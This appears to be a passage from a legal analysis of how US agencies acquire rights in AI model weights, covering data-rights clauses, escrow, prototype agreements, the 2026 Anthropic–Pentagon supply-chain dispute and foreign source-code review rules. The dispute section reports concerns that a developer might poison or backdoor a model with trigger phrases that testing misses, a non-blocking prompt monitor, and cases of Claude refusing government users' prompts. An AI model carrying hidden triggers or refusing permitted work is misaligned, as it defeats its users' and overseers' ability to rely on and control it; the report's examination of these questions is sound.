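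If the contract includes the **deferred ordering** clause, now numbered 252.227-7995, the agency may still be able to order software or technical data that it didn't order at first. It can do so at any time during the contract and for three years after it accepts the last item other than software or technical data, or after the contract ends. The developer must deliver what the agency orders, and the agency pays for converting it into the right form, copying it and sending it.

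However, the clause covers only what the developer first created in performing the contract. The agency could order the adapter but not the base weights, which the adapter needs to work. If the developer had changed the base weights directly, the agency could argue that the whole new file was first created under the contract. The developer would object that most of what is valuable in the file predates the contract.

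A contract for commercial software may also lack the clause. In comments on an earlier version of the rules, NDIA, a defence industry association, stressed that officials were supposed to use the clause for non-commercial technical data, not commercial data.

The February 2026 rewrite removed a separate clause on **deferred delivery**, which let an agency call later for an item the contract had identified at the start. An agency that thinks it may need the weights one day can instead negotiate a priced option, which the brochure recommended for agencies unsure of their needs. The agency and the developer would agree on what the developer must deliver, the licence and the price while the agency could still choose another company.

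A developer, by contrast, risks delivering something by accident. Evans and Conroy warn that an agency may obtain a database through an unrestricted right to audit quality or security, or through a vague list of deliverables. A developer that lets auditors inspect its weights should have the contract state that inspection does not count as delivery.

### Labels on a file of numbers

A company that wants to deliver non-commercial software with restrictions must list the software before the award and explain the reason for the restrictions. It must then put the prescribed wording on the software, its container or the document that comes with it. If it sends the software electronically, it must include a notice in the transmission.

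If the company forgets the label, the government presumes that it has unlimited rights. The company then has six months, or longer if the contracting officer allows it, to ask for permission to add the label. It must show that the omission was inadvertent and the restriction is justified, and accept that the government is not liable for anything it did with the software in the meantime. Officials should grant permission only if the software has not left the government, or left it only with restrictions. So if an agency has already given an unlabelled checkpoint to another contractor without restrictions, the developer may not be able to add the label and restrict the government's rights.

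A developer can easily make this mistake because it may deliver new weights every few weeks. It should automatically put the label in the file, where the format allows, and in the accompanying documents. Anyone who copies the weights must copy the label too.

The current rules prescribe a label for restricted-rights software that still refers to clause 252.227-7014, which the rewrite that produced those rules abolished. A developer that corrected the number could technically be using the wrong label, although it would normally have 60 days to fix it after a complaint.

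The government can generally challenge even a correctly labeled restriction for six years after final payment or delivery, whichever is later, if it has reasonable grounds. The developer then has 60 days to respond, unless it gets an extension, and needs records to prove that it paid for the work. For a fine-tuned model, this means keeping the original weights, the training logs and the accounts that show who paid for each training run. The agency must normally respect the restriction until any appeal is over, but its head can override this in urgent or compelling circumstances.

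### Could escrow protect both sides?

Under an escrow agreement, a third party keeps a copy of the weights and releases it to the agency only if a specified event occurs, usually the developer's bankruptcy or its decision to stop supporting the product. This gives the agency some protection against losing a model it depends on.

The standard data-rights clauses described above don't set up an escrow, so the agency and the developer have to negotiate one. They would need to include the code that runs the model as well as the weights, test that the stored copy works, and replace it whenever the developer updates the model. They would also have to agree on a licence that takes effect on release from escrow, or the agency could receive a file it had no right to run. American bankruptcy law generally lets a customer keep its rights under a software licence and a related escrow agreement even if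 the bankrupt company's trustee rejects the contract.

Escrow adds a security risk because the third party becomes another target for thieves. Giving the agency an encrypted copy and leaving only the key with the third party can reduce that risk.

The parties would probably find it hardest to agree on what triggers the release of the weights. An agency might want them released if the developer cut off service in a dispute over how the agency was using the model. A developer that agreed to this would lose most of its power to enforce its usage policy, so developers have good reason to limit the triggers to bankruptcy and abandonment.

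### What can a prototype agreement change?

The Pentagon can avoid most of these default rules by using a prototype agreement under 10 U.S.C. § 4022, which lawyers call an "other transaction". The FAR and DFARS clauses on data rights do not automatically apply to these agreements because they are not ordinary procurement contracts. The department can use one if, for example, a company outside the traditional defence industry plays a significant part, or if non-government parties pay at least a third of the cost. Most AI developers meet the first condition. In June 2025 the Pentagon announced a prototype agreement with OpenAI worth up to $200 million, but did not mention weights in the announcement.

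The agency and the developer can negotiate terms that suit a model much better than the standard ones. In the fine-tuning example, they could agree that the agency owns the adapter and may run a sealed copy of the base model on one classified network, with no limit on the number of chips. The contract could also let the agency retrain its copy but not give the result to other developers, and require it to delete the base model when the project ends.

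This freedom can also favour the government. The DFARS rule against requiring a company to give up rights in privately developed software does not automatically apply, so the Pentagon could ask for an unsealed copy of the weights as a condition of the deal. A developer with several large commercial customers can refuse, but a start-up that needs the money may not feel able to.

Omissions are also more dangerous in a prototype agreement, because no standard clause will fill the gap. An agency could pay for a successful prototype and then find it has no right to copy it. Burr & Forman's *DoD Updates Guidance on Acquisition of Contractor Technical Data* describes a revised Pentagon manual on ordering data that also covers these agreements. The law firm advises companies to match every deliverable to a specific level of rights and be ready to negotiate special licences and prices.

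If the Pentagon chose the developer competitively and the prototype succeeds, the Pentagon can award a follow-on production contract without another competition. That may be an ordinary procurement contract, in which case the standard clauses apply again. The developer and the agency might then disagree about whether money spent under the prototype agreement counts as government funding, since the funding test refers to costs charged to a "government contract". They can avoid this dispute by specifying in the prototype agreement which rights in the weights will carry over to the production contract.

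## What happens when a developer refuses the government's contract terms?

A developer can refuse the US government's contract terms, and the government can then buy from someone else. A 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon tested what else the government may do. Anthropic would not let the military use its Claude models for every lawful purpose, so the Pentagon excluded the company from its supply chain on national security grounds. In August a federal judge in California ruled for Anthropic, and in September an appeals court in Washington ruled for the government under a different statute.

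The fullest account of the facts is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Its author, Judge Rita Lin, relied mainly on evidence that neither side contested. (Both courts call the Pentagon the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense.)

### How did the military receive Claude?

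American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before giving it a Top Secret facility clearance. In July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

Anthropic trains the commercial version of Claude to avoid harmful behaviour, runs safeguards that can detect and sometimes interrupt harmful use, and requires customers to accept a usage policy. Claude Gov has almost none of those safeguards. A monitor gives each prompt a risk score, but it cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see the scores.

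The Pentagon's usage policy was looser than the commercial one. By January 2026 it allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. It had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a model could choose a target and launch a strike by itself.

Anthropic's role in deploying a model on military systems ends when it hands the model to the Pentagon or its main contractor. The Pentagon and outside cloud companies test the model before anyone uses it in operations. After that, the model stays fixed. Anthropic cannot read the prompts, alter the model or shut it off. It can offer a newer model, but the Pentagon decides whether to install it.

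If an officer had used Claude to run an autonomous weapon, Anthropic could not have seen or stopped it. Under the usage policy, the company could only have made a legal complaint, and only if it found out. The model's trained refusals might still have blocked the request, and the two courts gave very different weight to this possibility.

### What did the Pentagon ask for?

In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's own AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every usage restriction and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth turned this demand into general policy. In a memorandum on AI strategy, he ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term in every contract through which the department buys AI services. (GSA's March draft clause for other agencies contained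 a similar term.)

Anthropic agreed to give up most of its restrictions but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon. Amodei thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, given the harm a mistake could cause. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes things possible that existing law "was not written to address", so limiting the Pentagon to "lawful use" would not rule them out. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it wanted one.

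The Pentagon mainly argued that officials who answer to voters should decide how the military fights. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank, filed the only outside brief for the government in the Washington case. Its lawyer Joel Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But in a statement from the institute, he objected to a company becoming embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations".

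Anthropic had no technical means to enforce its veto, which weakens this argument, but the contract alone could still have made a commander hesitate. Michael recalled a December meeting at which Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception. A commander under attack would not want to wait for that call.

On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy. According to Heck, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses", and made two threats:

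- He would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and stop it working with the Pentagon, anyone affiliated with the Pentagon, or any other agency.
- Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, writing that the company could not "in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted.

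### What did the government do?

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump announced on social media that every federal agency must immediately stop using Anthropic's technology. He allowed six months for agencies such as the Pentagon to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth said he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He also said that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with the company.

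Taken literally, that last order would have stopped a cloud company with a Pentagon contract from renting Anthropic the servers it needs to run Claude for private customers. The government's lawyers later conceded that no statute authorised the order.

A **supply-chain risk designation** is a finding that excludes a supplier's products from specified government systems on security grounds. Hegseth made two, both dated 3 March, under different statutes. Just Security describes the first statute, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, as a tailored power to override normal contracting and protect the most sensitive military systems. The second, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 and is broader in several ways.

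| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| **Who can use it** | The defense secretary and a few other officials | The head of any executive agency |
| **Who must pose the risk** | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| **What the risk is** | Sabotage, malicious insertion of unwanted functions, or other subversion of a national security system | Sabotage, malicious insertion, data extraction, or other manipulation of information technology the statute covers |
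| **What it can exclude** | The supplier's products from national security systems, including through subcontracts | Contracts with the supplier, and subcontracts that use it to do work for the agency |
| **Which court decided** | Federal court in California | D.C. Circuit, the only court the statute allows |
| **Result** | Unlawful (27 August) | Lawful (25 September) |

Under both statutes, the official must find in writing that the exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. Section 4713 of the U.S. Code, *Authorities relating to mitigating supply chain risks*, also requires a joint recommendation from the agency's chief acquisition officer and chief information officer, and notice to the supplier, before the agency acts. An agency can act first and give notice later if it has an urgent national security interest.

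Many agencies stopped using Claude within hours of the president's post. One of Anthropic's partners switched to a competitor's model for a non-defence contract with the Food and Drug Administration. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns. The company estimated that the full set of measures would eliminate between half and all of its defence-related revenue and cut its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

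The negotiations continued regardless. On 4 March, the day after the designations, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

Anthropic sued in both courts on 9 March. On 26 March Judge Lin suspended the measures before her. PBS's *Appeals court decides against Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle* reports that the administration then removed the labels and let government staff and contractors keep using Claude. But on 8 April the appeals court refused to suspend the § 4713 exclusion. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of courts managing how the military gets vital AI during a war.

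### Could Anthropic have sabotaged the model?

In the California case, the government's whole explanation for the § 3252 designation was a four-page memo that Michael wrote on 2 March. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations" if it thought someone had crossed its red lines. He also warned that the model could "drift" as Anthropic introduced new data and could contain hidden biases or backdoors.

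The government gradually abandoned most of this. In a declaration on 17 March, Michael repeated that Anthropic might alter Claude or shut it off during an operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he discussed only the risk from updates. By the summer the government's lawyers were arguing that Anthropic might "poison" a future version, and they said that real-time access was not the Pentagon's "true concern".

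Judge Lin found no basis for the original fear that Anthropic could interfere with a deployed model, because the model is fixed and Anthropic cannot access it. She noted that the Pentagon tests each new model and chooses when to install it, and that the government had offered no evidence that its tests would miss a planted flaw. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

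Judge Lin's finding about deployed models looks solid, and the government stopped contesting it. Her finding about updates is technically weaker, because tests can miss behaviour that a developer has trained a model to show only after a secret phrase. But she had to decide on the evidence, and the government gave her none on this point. Every supplier of closed models poses the same risk, so that risk can't explain why the Pentagon excluded only Anthropic.

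The government's remaining argument was that Anthropic's hostility in the press, and its questions about how the military used Claude, meant the Pentagon could no longer trust the company to keep its models sound.

### Why did Anthropic win in California?

Judge Lin found that the president's order to all agencies, Hegseth's announcement, and the § 3252 designation were all unlawful, for several independent reasons.

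She read § 3252 as a law about covert acts by hostile parties, such as hiding malicious code in a component. Anthropic had openly told its customer which terms it would not accept. She reasoned that if stubborn bargaining could make a supplier an "adversary", the word would not limit the defense secretary at all.

The Pentagon's rules require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but this one came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time. Hegseth also had to tell Congress which less intrusive measures he had considered, but his letters did not discuss any. The obvious one was to stop buying Claude, with the help Anthropic had offered. The government replied that Anthropic could still have been a subcontractor, but Michael's memo had not raised that problem, and ordinary purchasing rules already contain ways to exclude subcontractors.

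To win its First Amendment retaliation claim, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's measures would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that its speech was a substantial reason for those measures. The government could still win by proving that it would have taken the same measures without the speech.

The government argued that it acted because Anthropic had refused a contract term, and that it would have seen the same risk if the company had kept quiet about the refusal. Judge Lin rejected this argument. The restrictions had been in place for two years without anyone at the Pentagon recording a supply-chain concern. Michael's memo attributed the rise in risk largely to Anthropic's conduct in the press, and the president and Hegseth announced their measures the day after Amodei's public statement. The government had also argued that Anthropic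 might secretly alter a model whatever the contract allowed. Judge Lin took this as a concession that accepting the Pentagon's terms would not have protected the company from the measures.

She also relied on the two threats of 24 February. Using the Defense Production Act would have meant treating Anthropic as essential to national security, which is hard to reconcile with calling it a danger. The government can partly answer this, since an official could sensibly want Claude without restrictions or not at all. But an official who expected Anthropic to poison its models would not want to force it to deliver more of them. The threat to use the Act is therefore strong evidence against the sabotage theory, but much weaker evidence against the Pentagon's complaint about terms.

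The Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process generally requires the government to give notice and a chance to respond before it takes away a protected interest. Judge Lin found that the measures had damaged Anthropic's reputation and taken away its right to compete for government work. She saw no emergency that could justify skipping these steps, and thought a conversation beforehand could have cleared up Michael's mistake about how Claude works. She drew on an August 2026 D.C. Circuit ruling in favour of Hesai, a company the Pentagon had put on a public list of Chinese military companies.

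Anthropic lost its separate claim that the president had no power to give such an order to the agencies. It also did not win a right to government business. Judge Lin had written in the March order, reproduced in *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling*, that everyone agreed the Pentagon could stop using Claude and find another supplier.

### Why did the government win in Washington?

The D.C. Circuit's decision in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) concerned only the § 4713 exclusion. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, Judge Neomi Rao joined it, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

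The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion that Claude posed a risk the statute covers. It gave three main reasons:

1. Anthropic admits that it builds restrictions into Claude that stop the model doing things the company wants to prevent.
2. On more than one occasion, those restrictions had stopped Claude from doing what government users asked.
3. The two sides had recently disagreed about whether the contract allowed the military to use Claude in an operation overseas, which left the Pentagon unsure that the model would perform as needed.

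Judge Lin had considered similar incidents and given them little weight. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) found that Claude refused some of its prompts, but the CDC was using the commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. An Anthropic executive had also questioned Claude's use in the operation in a comment to a software vendor, but Amodei told the Pentagon before the exclusion that the company had no objection.

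The two courts largely used this evidence to address different questions. Judge Lin considered whether it suggested that Anthropic would secretly sabotage its own product, and a few refused prompts at a health agency plainly do not suggest that. The D.C. Circuit also considered whether Claude would do what the military asked. Refused prompts are reasonable evidence on that question, though weaker for Claude Gov than for the commercial model.

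The wording of § 4713 makes the D.C. Circuit's question easier to justify. The statute covers risks from "any person", so the government did not have to call Anthropic an adversary. It also covers the risk that someone may "otherwise manipulate" a product's design to deny or disrupt its use. A developer that trains a model to refuse certain requests is, in a literal sense, shaping its design to deny some uses.

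The phrase "otherwise manipulate" comes at the end of a list that starts with sabotage, malicious functions and data extraction. Courts often read such a phrase as covering only things similar to the other items, and a safety feature that the supplier describes to its customers is not much like sabotage. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the court for basing key parts of its ruling on a dictionary when Congress's own words point to different threats. That criticism seems persuasive, because on the literal reading almost any deliberate limit in a product could count as a supply-chain risk.

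On due process, the majority held that the Pentagon had promptly told Anthropic of the exclusion and the reasons for it, and had then given the company a fair chance to contest it. Both the notice and the chance to respond came after the exclusion, as § 4713 permits in urgent cases. Anthropic requested reconsideration and received the government's decision in early June.

The free-speech rulings are the hardest to reconcile. The D.C. Circuit majority held that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the department considered essential, not for supporting AI regulation. Judge Lin had found that public criticism was a substantial reason for the government's actions. The rulings differ partly because Lin reviewed a set of actions that included the president's attack on a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and a legally indefensible ban on private business, while the D.C. Circuit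 reviewed one procurement decision. Yet Hegseth made both designations against the same company on the same day, so it is hard to believe that he used one to punish speech and the other only to enforce a contract policy.

### Is the dispute over?

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably grant the request, since it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, but the split between the judges and the conflict with the California judgment also make a rehearing more likely.

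In California, the government appealed against Judge Lin's March order, and both sides then asked the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, to wait for the ruling in Washington. It is unclear whether the government has also appealed against her August judgment.

For now, the Pentagon can refuse to buy from Anthropic and can bar its contractors from using Claude in their work for the department. The D.C. Circuit's ruling does not stop civilian agencies from buying Claude, and defence contractors may still use Claude in work for other customers.

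### How free is a developer to refuse?

Anthropic kept its two restrictions, and nobody forced it to supply a model without them. In that sense, a developer is free to refuse a contract term. But the D.C. Circuit's ruling means that refusing could cost a developer much more than one sale, because an exclusion also applies to its sales through other contractors. If many other firms use the developer's models in their products, those sales may be worth more than its own government contracts.

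*D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA, warns that the decision widens what can count as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors more uncertain. Every leading developer trains its models to refuse some requests, and the head of any agency can use § 4713. An agency that disliked a developer's position on contract terms could therefore cite the same kind of evidence the Pentagon used.

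The ruling still has limits. The Pentagon could cite both a specific disagreement about a military operation and the trained refusals, and another agency might not be able to. The statute covers only an agency's own purchases and the work its contractors do for it. Nothing in the ruling supports Hegseth's order that military suppliers stop all business with Anthropic, an order that would have done the company far more damage.

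Anthropic's experience may deter other developers from objecting to contract terms, even if no agency acts against them. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. A supplier that privately shares those concerns now knows that raising them could mean losing billions of dollars and spending months in court, even if it eventually wins.

Hegseth never carried out his threat to use the Defense Production Act, so no court has decided whether he could have made Anthropic supply Claude on the Pentagon's terms. Excluding a developer keeps its newer models from the agency that wanted them, which may be why the government did not apply the exclusion consistently. In April the press reported that the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun using Anthropic's new Mythos model.

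The government came closest to compelling Anthropic over the phase-out of its services. Hegseth announced that the company "will continue to provide" them for up to six months, and the president threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if it was unhelpful. Neither named a law that would require a company to keep serving a customer that had just banned it. Anthropic had already offered to help with the transition, so the government never had to establish whether such a law exists. The Pentagon also held working copies of Anthropic's models that the company could not switch off, and it needed Anthropic's cooperation mainly for permission to use them and for newer models.

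## Must a supplier disclose the access it gives to foreign governments?

American law may require a defence supplier to disclose that it let a foreign government review its code, but the Pentagon has not finished the rule that would put this duty into its contracts. Even under the draft rule, a developer that gave a foreign government a copy of its model's weights would probably not have to disclose it.

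The Pentagon cares about foreign reviews because customers in different countries often run the same software. If one government's inspectors find a flaw and keep it secret, they can use it against any other government with the same product. Similarly, someone who can study an AI model's weights can search for inputs that make it misbehave, and those inputs will work on an identical copy elsewhere.

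### What did Russia see of the Pentagon's software?

In 2016 Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), an American technology company, wanted to sell its ArcSight software to Russian state bodies. ArcSight collects activity records from a network's servers, firewalls and computers, and warns analysts of possible attacks. To get the certification it needed, HPE let Echelon, a Russian testing company, review the source code on behalf of a Russian defence agency. The Pentagon also used ArcSight, including on a network that carries classified information. Reuters first reported the review in October 2017, in an article which Fortune published as *HP Enterprise Let Russia Scrutinize Cyberdefense System Used by Pentagon*.

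HPE said the reviewers worked under close supervision at its research centre outside Russia, and that no code left the building. These precautions are sensible, but a reviewer can remember a flaw without copying anything. Echelon's directors wrote in 2014 that the company found vulnerabilities in half of the software it reviewed. Its president said he had to report them to the Russian government, but only after telling the developer and getting its permission.

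The review created a risk, but there is no public evidence that it did any damage. Nobody Reuters spoke to knew of a hack that resulted from it. Alan Paller, who founded a cyber-security training institute, pointed out that attackers would still have to get past firewalls and other defences.

The agency that runs the Pentagon's networks said that HPE had not told it about the review, and that military contracts did not specifically require suppliers to disclose such reviews. The agency had not asked for a source code review before buying ArcSight, so the Russian inspectors may have known the code better than the American customer. By 2017 the Pentagon would also have struggled to switch products. Its logistics agency had written that it could not consider competitors without overhauling its systems, because ArcSight was "so embedded" in them.

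Other companies faced the same choice. Cisco and SAP agreed to Russian reviews, while the security firm Symantec decided in 2016 to refuse any review that a government demanded as a condition of entering its market. Its competitor McAfee made a similar move the next year (Fortune, 2017). Rob Joyce, then the White House's cyber-security coordinator, called such demands "problematic" and saw them as partly protectionist (Fortune, 2017).

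### What would a supplier have to disclose?

Senator Shaheen, a Democrat, wrote to the defence secretary about ArcSight two weeks after the story appeared (Shaheen, 2017). In May 2018, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved three sections on "risks posed by providers of information technology with obligations to foreign governments", according to Covington's *Senate Armed Services Committee Proposes Expansive but Unclear Software Review Provisions* (2018). Congress then passed section 1655 of the defence authorization act for 2019, and the timing suggests that ArcSight was one of the reasons.

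Section 1655 bars the Pentagon from using certain kinds of technology unless the supplier makes disclosures about foreign access to its code. The department took six years to propose a rule to carry this out, which lawyers know as DFARS Case 2018-D064. The draft, in the Federal Register's *Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement* (2024), covers information technology, cyber-security, industrial control systems and weapons, and an AI model would almost certainly count as information technology. Each bidder would have to answer three questions:

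1. Since 12 August 2013, has it let a foreign government or "foreign person" review the source code of anything the Pentagon uses or intends to use? If it developed a non-commercial product for the Pentagon, the question covers all of that product's computer code.
2. Is it under an obligation to allow such a review, as a condition of a sale or other transaction with a foreign government?
3. Has it held or sought an American export licence for technology containing code that it custom-developed for a non-commercial Pentagon product?

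The start date is fixed at five years before the act became law, so a company bidding today would have to check more than 13 years of dealings. The Pentagon estimated that each disclosure would take half an hour. That may be right for a small firm that has never sold abroad, but it is hard to believe for a company like Cisco.

The supplier would enter its answers in a Pentagon database and keep them up to date throughout the contract. Officials could not award or extend a contract without those answers. The rule would also apply to subcontractors at every level, so a developer whose model reached the Pentagon through a reseller would have to make its own disclosures. Inside Government Contracts' *Department of Defense Publishes Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2024) adds that the draft treats American and foreign companies alike.

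The only exception is for open-source software, whose users can read, change and redistribute the source code. A model with public weights doesn't automatically qualify, because the developer might have kept some of the code private or the licence might restrict what users may do.

#### Commercial products

Laws like section 1655 normally don't apply when the Pentagon buys commercial products, unless a senior official finds in writing that an exemption would not be in the department's best interest. The Pentagon said it intended to make that finding, arguing that so much of the technology Congress had in mind is commercial that an exemption would undermine the law. ArcSight is an example that supports this argument, since it was an off-the-shelf product.

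SIIA, a software trade association, and several other industry groups objected that the draft went further than Congress had, particularly for commercial products, and could drive companies out of defence work. They have a point. By the Pentagon's own account, for the source code of products the department uses, section 1655 requires disclosure of reviews by governments on a list, required elsewhere in the act, of countries that pose a cyber-security risk. The draft leaves out the list and covers reviews by any foreign government or foreign person, which, read literally, would include a company's own engineers in Toronto.

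In May 2026, the Pentagon proposed a separate, milder rule on foreign ownership of its suppliers. That rule would exempt commercial products unless a senior official decides that a contract raises a security concern, according to Cooley's *DoD Targets Foreign Ownership Disclosure in Proposed DFARS Rule* (2026). The Pentagon might add a similar exemption to the code rule, though the two rules have different purposes.

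### What could the Pentagon do with the answers?

A supplier that discloses foreign access does not automatically lose the contract. If the defense secretary decides that a disclosure reveals a risk to national security systems or data, he must take whatever measures he considers appropriate to reduce it. He can also attach enforceable conditions to the purchase. For an AI model, he might require extra tests or advance notice of the next foreign review.

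He could also consider excluding the supplier under 10 U.S.C. § 3252, the narrower of the two statutes the Pentagon used against Anthropic. The Pentagon's current supply-chain rules, in the Department of War's *Class Deviation* (2026), keep this power. The statute requires a risk from "an adversary". A review by a Russian defence agency could be evidence of that risk, but a safety test by a British institute hardly could.

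### Is the rule in force?

The rule is not in force. The Pentagon stopped taking comments on the draft on 14 January 2025 and does not appear to have finalized or withdrawn it since.

The statute behind the rule, section 1655, may have changed too. Wilson (2025) reports in *FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act* that Congress amended or repealed 86 provisions of earlier defence acts in December 2025 to simplify purchasing. A company would need to check whether section 1655 was one of them to know its current obligations.

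If section 1655 survived, it binds the Pentagon even without a rule. But it doesn't cover commercial products until an official makes the written finding, so a developer that sells the Pentagon its ordinary public model probably owes no disclosure under it today. It's less certain whether a developer that builds a model specially for the Pentagon owes disclosure, because an official could write the questions into its contract.

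### Are weights "code"?

The draft defines source code as code written in a human-readable programming language, which a compiler later translates for the machine. Weights plainly don't fit this definition, because people don't write them and can't read them the way a programmer reads a program.

For products developed for the Pentagon, the draft uses the term "computer code", which is a little broader. But its definition is close to that of "computer program" in the Pentagon's data-rights rules, and weights don't fit that definition well either.

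The Pentagon could still argue that weights are a very long set of rules for turning an input into an output. The developer has the better argument, partly because the Pentagon did not use the broader term "computer software" from its own data-rights rules.

As a result, a company would have to report that a foreign inspector had read the code that loads its model, but not that the inspector had taken a copy of the model itself. The Pentagon could fix this by adding "model weights" to the final rule.

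### A developer that works with a foreign testing institute

Suppose an American developer sells its commercial model to the Pentagon and also gives Britain's AI Security Institute internal access to each new version. The institute is part of the British government, so the draft's first question could apply. But sending the model questions or examining its weights or internal activity is not a review of source code. The developer would have something to disclose if it also let the institute's staff read the code that runs the model, which they might need to do to design their experiments. The narrower wording of section 1655 would require this disclosure only if Britain were on the list of risky countries, which is very unlikely.

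The second question wouldn't apply, because the testing is voluntary. It probably wouldn't apply to the EU's power to inspect models either. That power covers a developer whether or not it sells to a European government, so it is not a condition of a transaction with one. If EU inspectors read the source code, though, the developer would have to report it under the first question. The objection that it had not "allowed" a review the law forced on it seems weak, since it would still have let the inspectors in.

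### A developer that no foreign government has approached

Suppose the developer has a research office in Shanghai. Chinese law requires organisations to assist intelligence work, but no official has ever asked the company for anything.

The developer could answer "no" to the draft's second question, because the duty in China's intelligence law does not depend on a sale to the Chinese state. The Pentagon's introduction to the rule, however, describes the question as whether a company "is under an obligation to allow" a review, and doesn't mention sales. On that wording, the answer would depend on whether article 7 of the intelligence law creates a standing duty or only a duty to respond to a specific request. But the company would sign the clause, not the introduction, so the clause's narrower wording should prevail.

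There is also a practical reason to prefer the narrow wording. Britain and Australia have assistance laws too, so if being subject to one were enough, nearly every global technology company would have to answer "yes", and the Pentagon would learn very little. But the narrow wording leaves out what Beijing could demand from a company in the future, which American officials worry about a great deal. Rules about who owns or controls a supplier address that more directly, as do the limits on foreign components in GSA's clause for civilian agencies.

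### What if the foreign order is secret?

Disclosure is hardest when a developer has received a foreign order that it may not talk about. If British officials used a secret order to inspect the source code of a model that the Pentagon also uses, the developer would need the Home Secretary's permission to reveal the order. But the Pentagon's draft has no exception for secret foreign orders, and a bidder must state that its disclosures are "current, accurate, and complete".

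If the developer tells the Pentagon, it breaks British law (and would commit a crime if the order were Australian). If it answers "no", it makes a false statement to get a government contract, which could expose it to prosecution and to liability under the False Claims Act. If it leaves the question blank, the Pentagon can't award it the contract. A large supplier that suddenly stopped bidding might also reveal the secret.

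American courts sometimes order a company to produce documents even though a foreign law forbids it, after weighing the two countries' interests. Those rulings offer little guidance for Pentagon contracts, because developers choose whether to bid. An official could say that a company that can't disclose the access it gives to foreign governments should not sell to the Pentagon.

The developer's best option is probably to ask the foreign government for permission to disclose the access confidentially. Britain let Apple brief a few senior American officials, so it might allow a similar conversation with the Pentagon. China would be much less likely to agree. Even with permission, the developer would need a suitable way to disclose the access, and the draft provides only the database.

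A company's structure could also keep the Pentagon from learning of a foreign government's order. The draft's question covers what "the Offeror" has allowed. If a separate foreign subsidiary received the order and kept it secret from its American parent, the parent could truthfully answer "no."

### Can trade agreements prevent these demands?

Some trade agreements stop governments from demanding source code as a condition of market access, but their exceptions are wide. The United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement, which took effect in 2020, is one of the strongest. No member country may require a company from another member to hand over its source code, or give access to it, before importing, selling or using its software there. The ban also covers "an algorithm expressed in that source code".

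Regulators and courts can still require the code for a specific investigation, inspection or legal proceeding if they protect it from unauthorised disclosure. The agreement's digital trade chapter also doesn't apply to government purchasing, so a government can refuse to buy a product unless it sees the code. This exception would have covered much of the ArcSight review even if Russia had signed such an agreement, because HPE wanted to sell to Russian government agencies.

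The Trans-Pacific trade pact known as the CPTPP, whose members include Japan, Australia and Britain, has a weaker ban. It protects only mass-market software and leaves out software used for critical infrastructure. The United States is not a member, and in October 2023 it withdrew its support for a source-code ban in talks at the World Trade Organization because the Biden administration wanted to remain free to regulate large technology companies.

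These agreements would do little to protect a developer's weights. They restrict conditions on trade, so they don't clearly cover an intelligence agency's order to a company that is already in the market, and they generally have exceptions for national security. Weights also don't fit well within "source code" or an algorithm expressed in it. If "code" is read narrowly enough that a developer needn't tell the Pentagon about foreign access to its weights, it also becomes harder to argue that a trade agreement bars a foreign government from demanding them.

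## What protects a model, and compensates its developer, after the government gets access?

The law protects a developer fairly well against officials publishing its secrets, but poorly against hackers stealing its weights from a government computer. If an agency orders an American developer to hand over its weights, the developer may well have a claim for compensation, though it would usually be paid only after the agency had its copy. A developer that hands over its weights to win a contract must rely mostly on the contract's terms.

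### Who can copy the weights, and who would notice?

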